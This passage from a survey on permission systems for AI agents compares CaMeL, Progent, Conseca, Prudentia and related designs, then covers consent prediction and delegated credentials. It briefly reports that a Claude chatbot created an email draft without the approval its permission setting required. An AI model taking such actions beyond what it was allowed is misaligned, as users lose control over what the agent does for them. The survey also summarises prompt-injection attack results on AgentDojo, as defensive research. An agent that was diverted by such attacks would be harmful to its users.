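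When software combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose the patient, the patient's old doctor and Dr Shah may read the blood results, while the patient, a physiotherapist and Dr Shah may read some notes about exercise. Only the patient and Dr Shah may read a summary of both. The rule is cautious, and after several combinations there may be nobody left who can read the result.

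Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write that defences of this kind, including CaMeL, can reduce task completion by up to 30%. They also think the usual comparison is unfair, because it allows the protected agent no human approvals but in effect allows the unprotected agent unlimited ones.

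| System | When software sets the limits | Tasks completed | Attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | At the start, with updates | About as many as without it | 1.0% succeeded on AgentDojo | Extra model calls and some approvals |
| Conseca | Once, at the start | 12.0 of 20, against 14.0 | Blocked one planted request where it didn't fit the task | Blocks some harmless steps |
| CaMeL | In the plan, then at each call | From comparable to up to 30% fewer | Nearly all failed on AgentDojo | The plan can't change after the agent reads something |

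The table can't rank the three, because the researchers used different tests and models.

### Successors in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built Prudentia on FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system that also tracks data. Prudentia gives the planning model the security rules so it can look for a plan that complies with them. The user can also endorse a whole email, so an email that lists ten jobs takes one decision instead of ten.

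With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action could finish 24% of AgentDojo tasks without needing an approval. FIDES raised this to 50% and Prudentia to 59%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 against 37) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%).

Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would reject any malicious action put to them, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents missed most of the dangerous actions. Prudentia requires approval far less often, which may help people concentrate, but carelessly endorsing one email could let through everything it requests. The assumption mattered less in a second set of tests, on simulated websites, because Prudentia needed no approvals there. No attack on it succeeded, while attackers diverted the unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of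 cases, depending on the model and site.

CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's plan before any of it runs. For example, a hospital could require the assistant to confirm a doctor's address before sending anything. If any route through the plan sends the results first, CaMeLoT rejects the plan and shows the planning model the faulty route so that the model can repair it. This avoids running half of a task that was going to fail. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

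Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems. None fully combined low user effort, formally defined policies, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most relied on frequent permission prompts or AI review. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with one of its permissions set to "Needs approval".

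### Predicting the user's answers

A policy can limit an agent to the data a task needs, but the user may not want to share all of it. Some researchers try to predict what the user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it. The researchers' software predicted each person's other answers from their earlier ones and from those of people who had answered similarly.

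The software correctly predicted people's decisions 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests they had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for its most confident predictions, but these covered just 26% of requests. If the software decided only those, then out of every 100 requests it would get one or two wrong and leave 74 to the user.

The software's 85.1% accuracy is only about 16 percentage points better than approving everything would have achieved, because about 69% of the decisions in the test were approvals. For someone with no history of decisions, the software was 66.9% accurate, but it refused most of what that person would have refused. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% when it had answers from one to four earlier tasks.

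The test also excluded every answer in which people wanted to be asked next time. On average, participants chose "always" for 34% of necessary data and "never" for 11%, so the test excluded more than half of these answers. Yan's participants were also reluctant to decide in advance. The software is therefore fairly good at predicting decisions that people are willing to make permanently, which may be the easier ones.

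Its mistakes varied with the type of data. It was right about payment details only 59% of the time, mostly because it withheld details people would have shared. In social matters it was too permissive, and granted 23% of the requests people had refused.

Newer work tries to make predictions more consistent. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, arrange permissions in a hierarchy, so that a model can't predict a yes for a narrow permission after predicting a no for the category that contains it. They report strong results on simulated and real data, with no such contradictions. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data from the 2025 study, points out that the same person may share their location with one app and refuse it to another. A correct hierarchy alone won't predict these differences.

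### Whether a predicted yes is consent

People already let assistants and relatives make small decisions for them. A patient who switches on a prediction system, and understands what it does, has arguably agreed to its answers in advance. People may not think very carefully about the clicks it replaces. In Yan's experiment, people were asked to approve 56 improper actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. A prediction based on someone's considered answers might represent them better than a hurried click.

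Consent is something a patient does, and software can only estimate whether they would do it. Even if the estimate is right, the patient has had no chance to ask a question or change their mind. The estimate is also based partly on strangers' choices, and people who agree about sharing their music history may disagree about sharing records of a psychiatric admission.

Predictions can also reproduce people's mistakes. When participants in the 2025 study wrongly believed that an assistant needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Software that predicted their choices perfectly would share the unneeded data just as often.

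Software that acts on a predicted yes is better described as using authority the user has delegated than as having the user's consent to a particular use. Users can reasonably delegate minor decisions if they can see what was decided and take the authority back. For medical records, software could use predictions mainly to decide when to ask, because wrongly predicting a yes may release a record for good, which is worse than asking the patient an unnecessary question. Wu and colleagues also want the software to refer uncertain cases to the user and let people revoke permissions. They present their software as a first exploration.

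### Credentials that record who authorised what

A policy on the patient's own computer doesn't help a hospital decide whether to trust a request. An ordinary access token shows that the patient connected some software, but it may not show which agent is acting or for what task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes credentials that let an outside party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for specific actions. The proposal builds on existing login standards, including OAuth.

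For the blood results, such a credential might name the patient and the assistant, allow the assistant to read three results once, and expire at five o'clock. The hospital could refuse any other request. It could keep the credential with its audit log so that an investigator could see who authorised each release.

As of 2026, such credentials are more developed in payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction, so that an agent can't use permission for one purchase to make another. OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that lets merchants verify agents. Outside payments, the limits are often looser. According to Zhou and Zhang, MCP and A2A, the main standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, cover authentication and broad scopes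 but not detailed limits on each operation.

Software can lose details when it turns a policy into a credential. A patient's policy may allow three results to go to Dr Shah, but if the credential grants only a general permission to send mail, the mail service can correctly accept it and deliver the results to anyone. Someone has to enforce the missing limits before the request reaches the service.

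Several valid credentials can also combine to allow more than the user authorized. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both obey their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Preventing this requires a shared record in which one agent reserves the purchase so that the other can't make it.

Revoking a credential doesn't necessarily cancel a message the assistant has already submitted, because by then only the mail service can stop it.

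### Wrong policies, vague tasks and unreadable rules

Tsai and Bagdasarian's own example shows how easily a policy can go wrong. A user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. According to the reason attached to the rule, recipients will be on the work email list, but the rule accepts any address at the company's domain. It also requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, so it would block a reply with the subject "Server down". Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that reasons match rules, but few people have an expert available for everyday tasks like sending an email.

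Translating plain language into permissions can also fail. Yan tested software that sorts tools into categories such as "delete something". When a user banned a category, the software failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

Vague requests make correct policies harder to write. "My last three blood results" could mean the results from three clinic visits or the last three lines of one report. The patient may also have two new doctors, which leaves the recipient unclear. The software can ask, but asking about every ambiguity would create another source of constant prompts. If it guesses wrong, the checker will still enforce the resulting policy.

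Asking users to approve the finished policy works only if they can understand it. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that turns an ordinary sentence into a formal permission for the user to review. But permissions can overlap, and the user has to notice when removing one leaves the same access in place under another. For example, if a patient has allowed access to "blood results" and to "all test results from 2026", deleting the first permission won't protect the 2026 blood results.

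Many designs give users even less control. Only six of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. In mid-2026 they also found that old sessions in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept their access to folders. As far as they could tell, users could permanently remove that access only by uninstalling the app or, possibly, through the operating system.

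Users' satisfaction does not reliably show whether they understand their permissions. Yan's participants reported a similarly high sense of control in all three designs, including the one that stopped the fewest improper actions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that systems keep an agent's permissions separate from the user's request, and keep those limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

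Software could make policies easier to judge by showing what they would do. For the blood results, the patient could see the names and dates of the three files, Dr Shah's address and the time the permission ends, along with one or two actions the checker would refuse. A patient who can't read a formal rule might still notice that one of the files is two years old.
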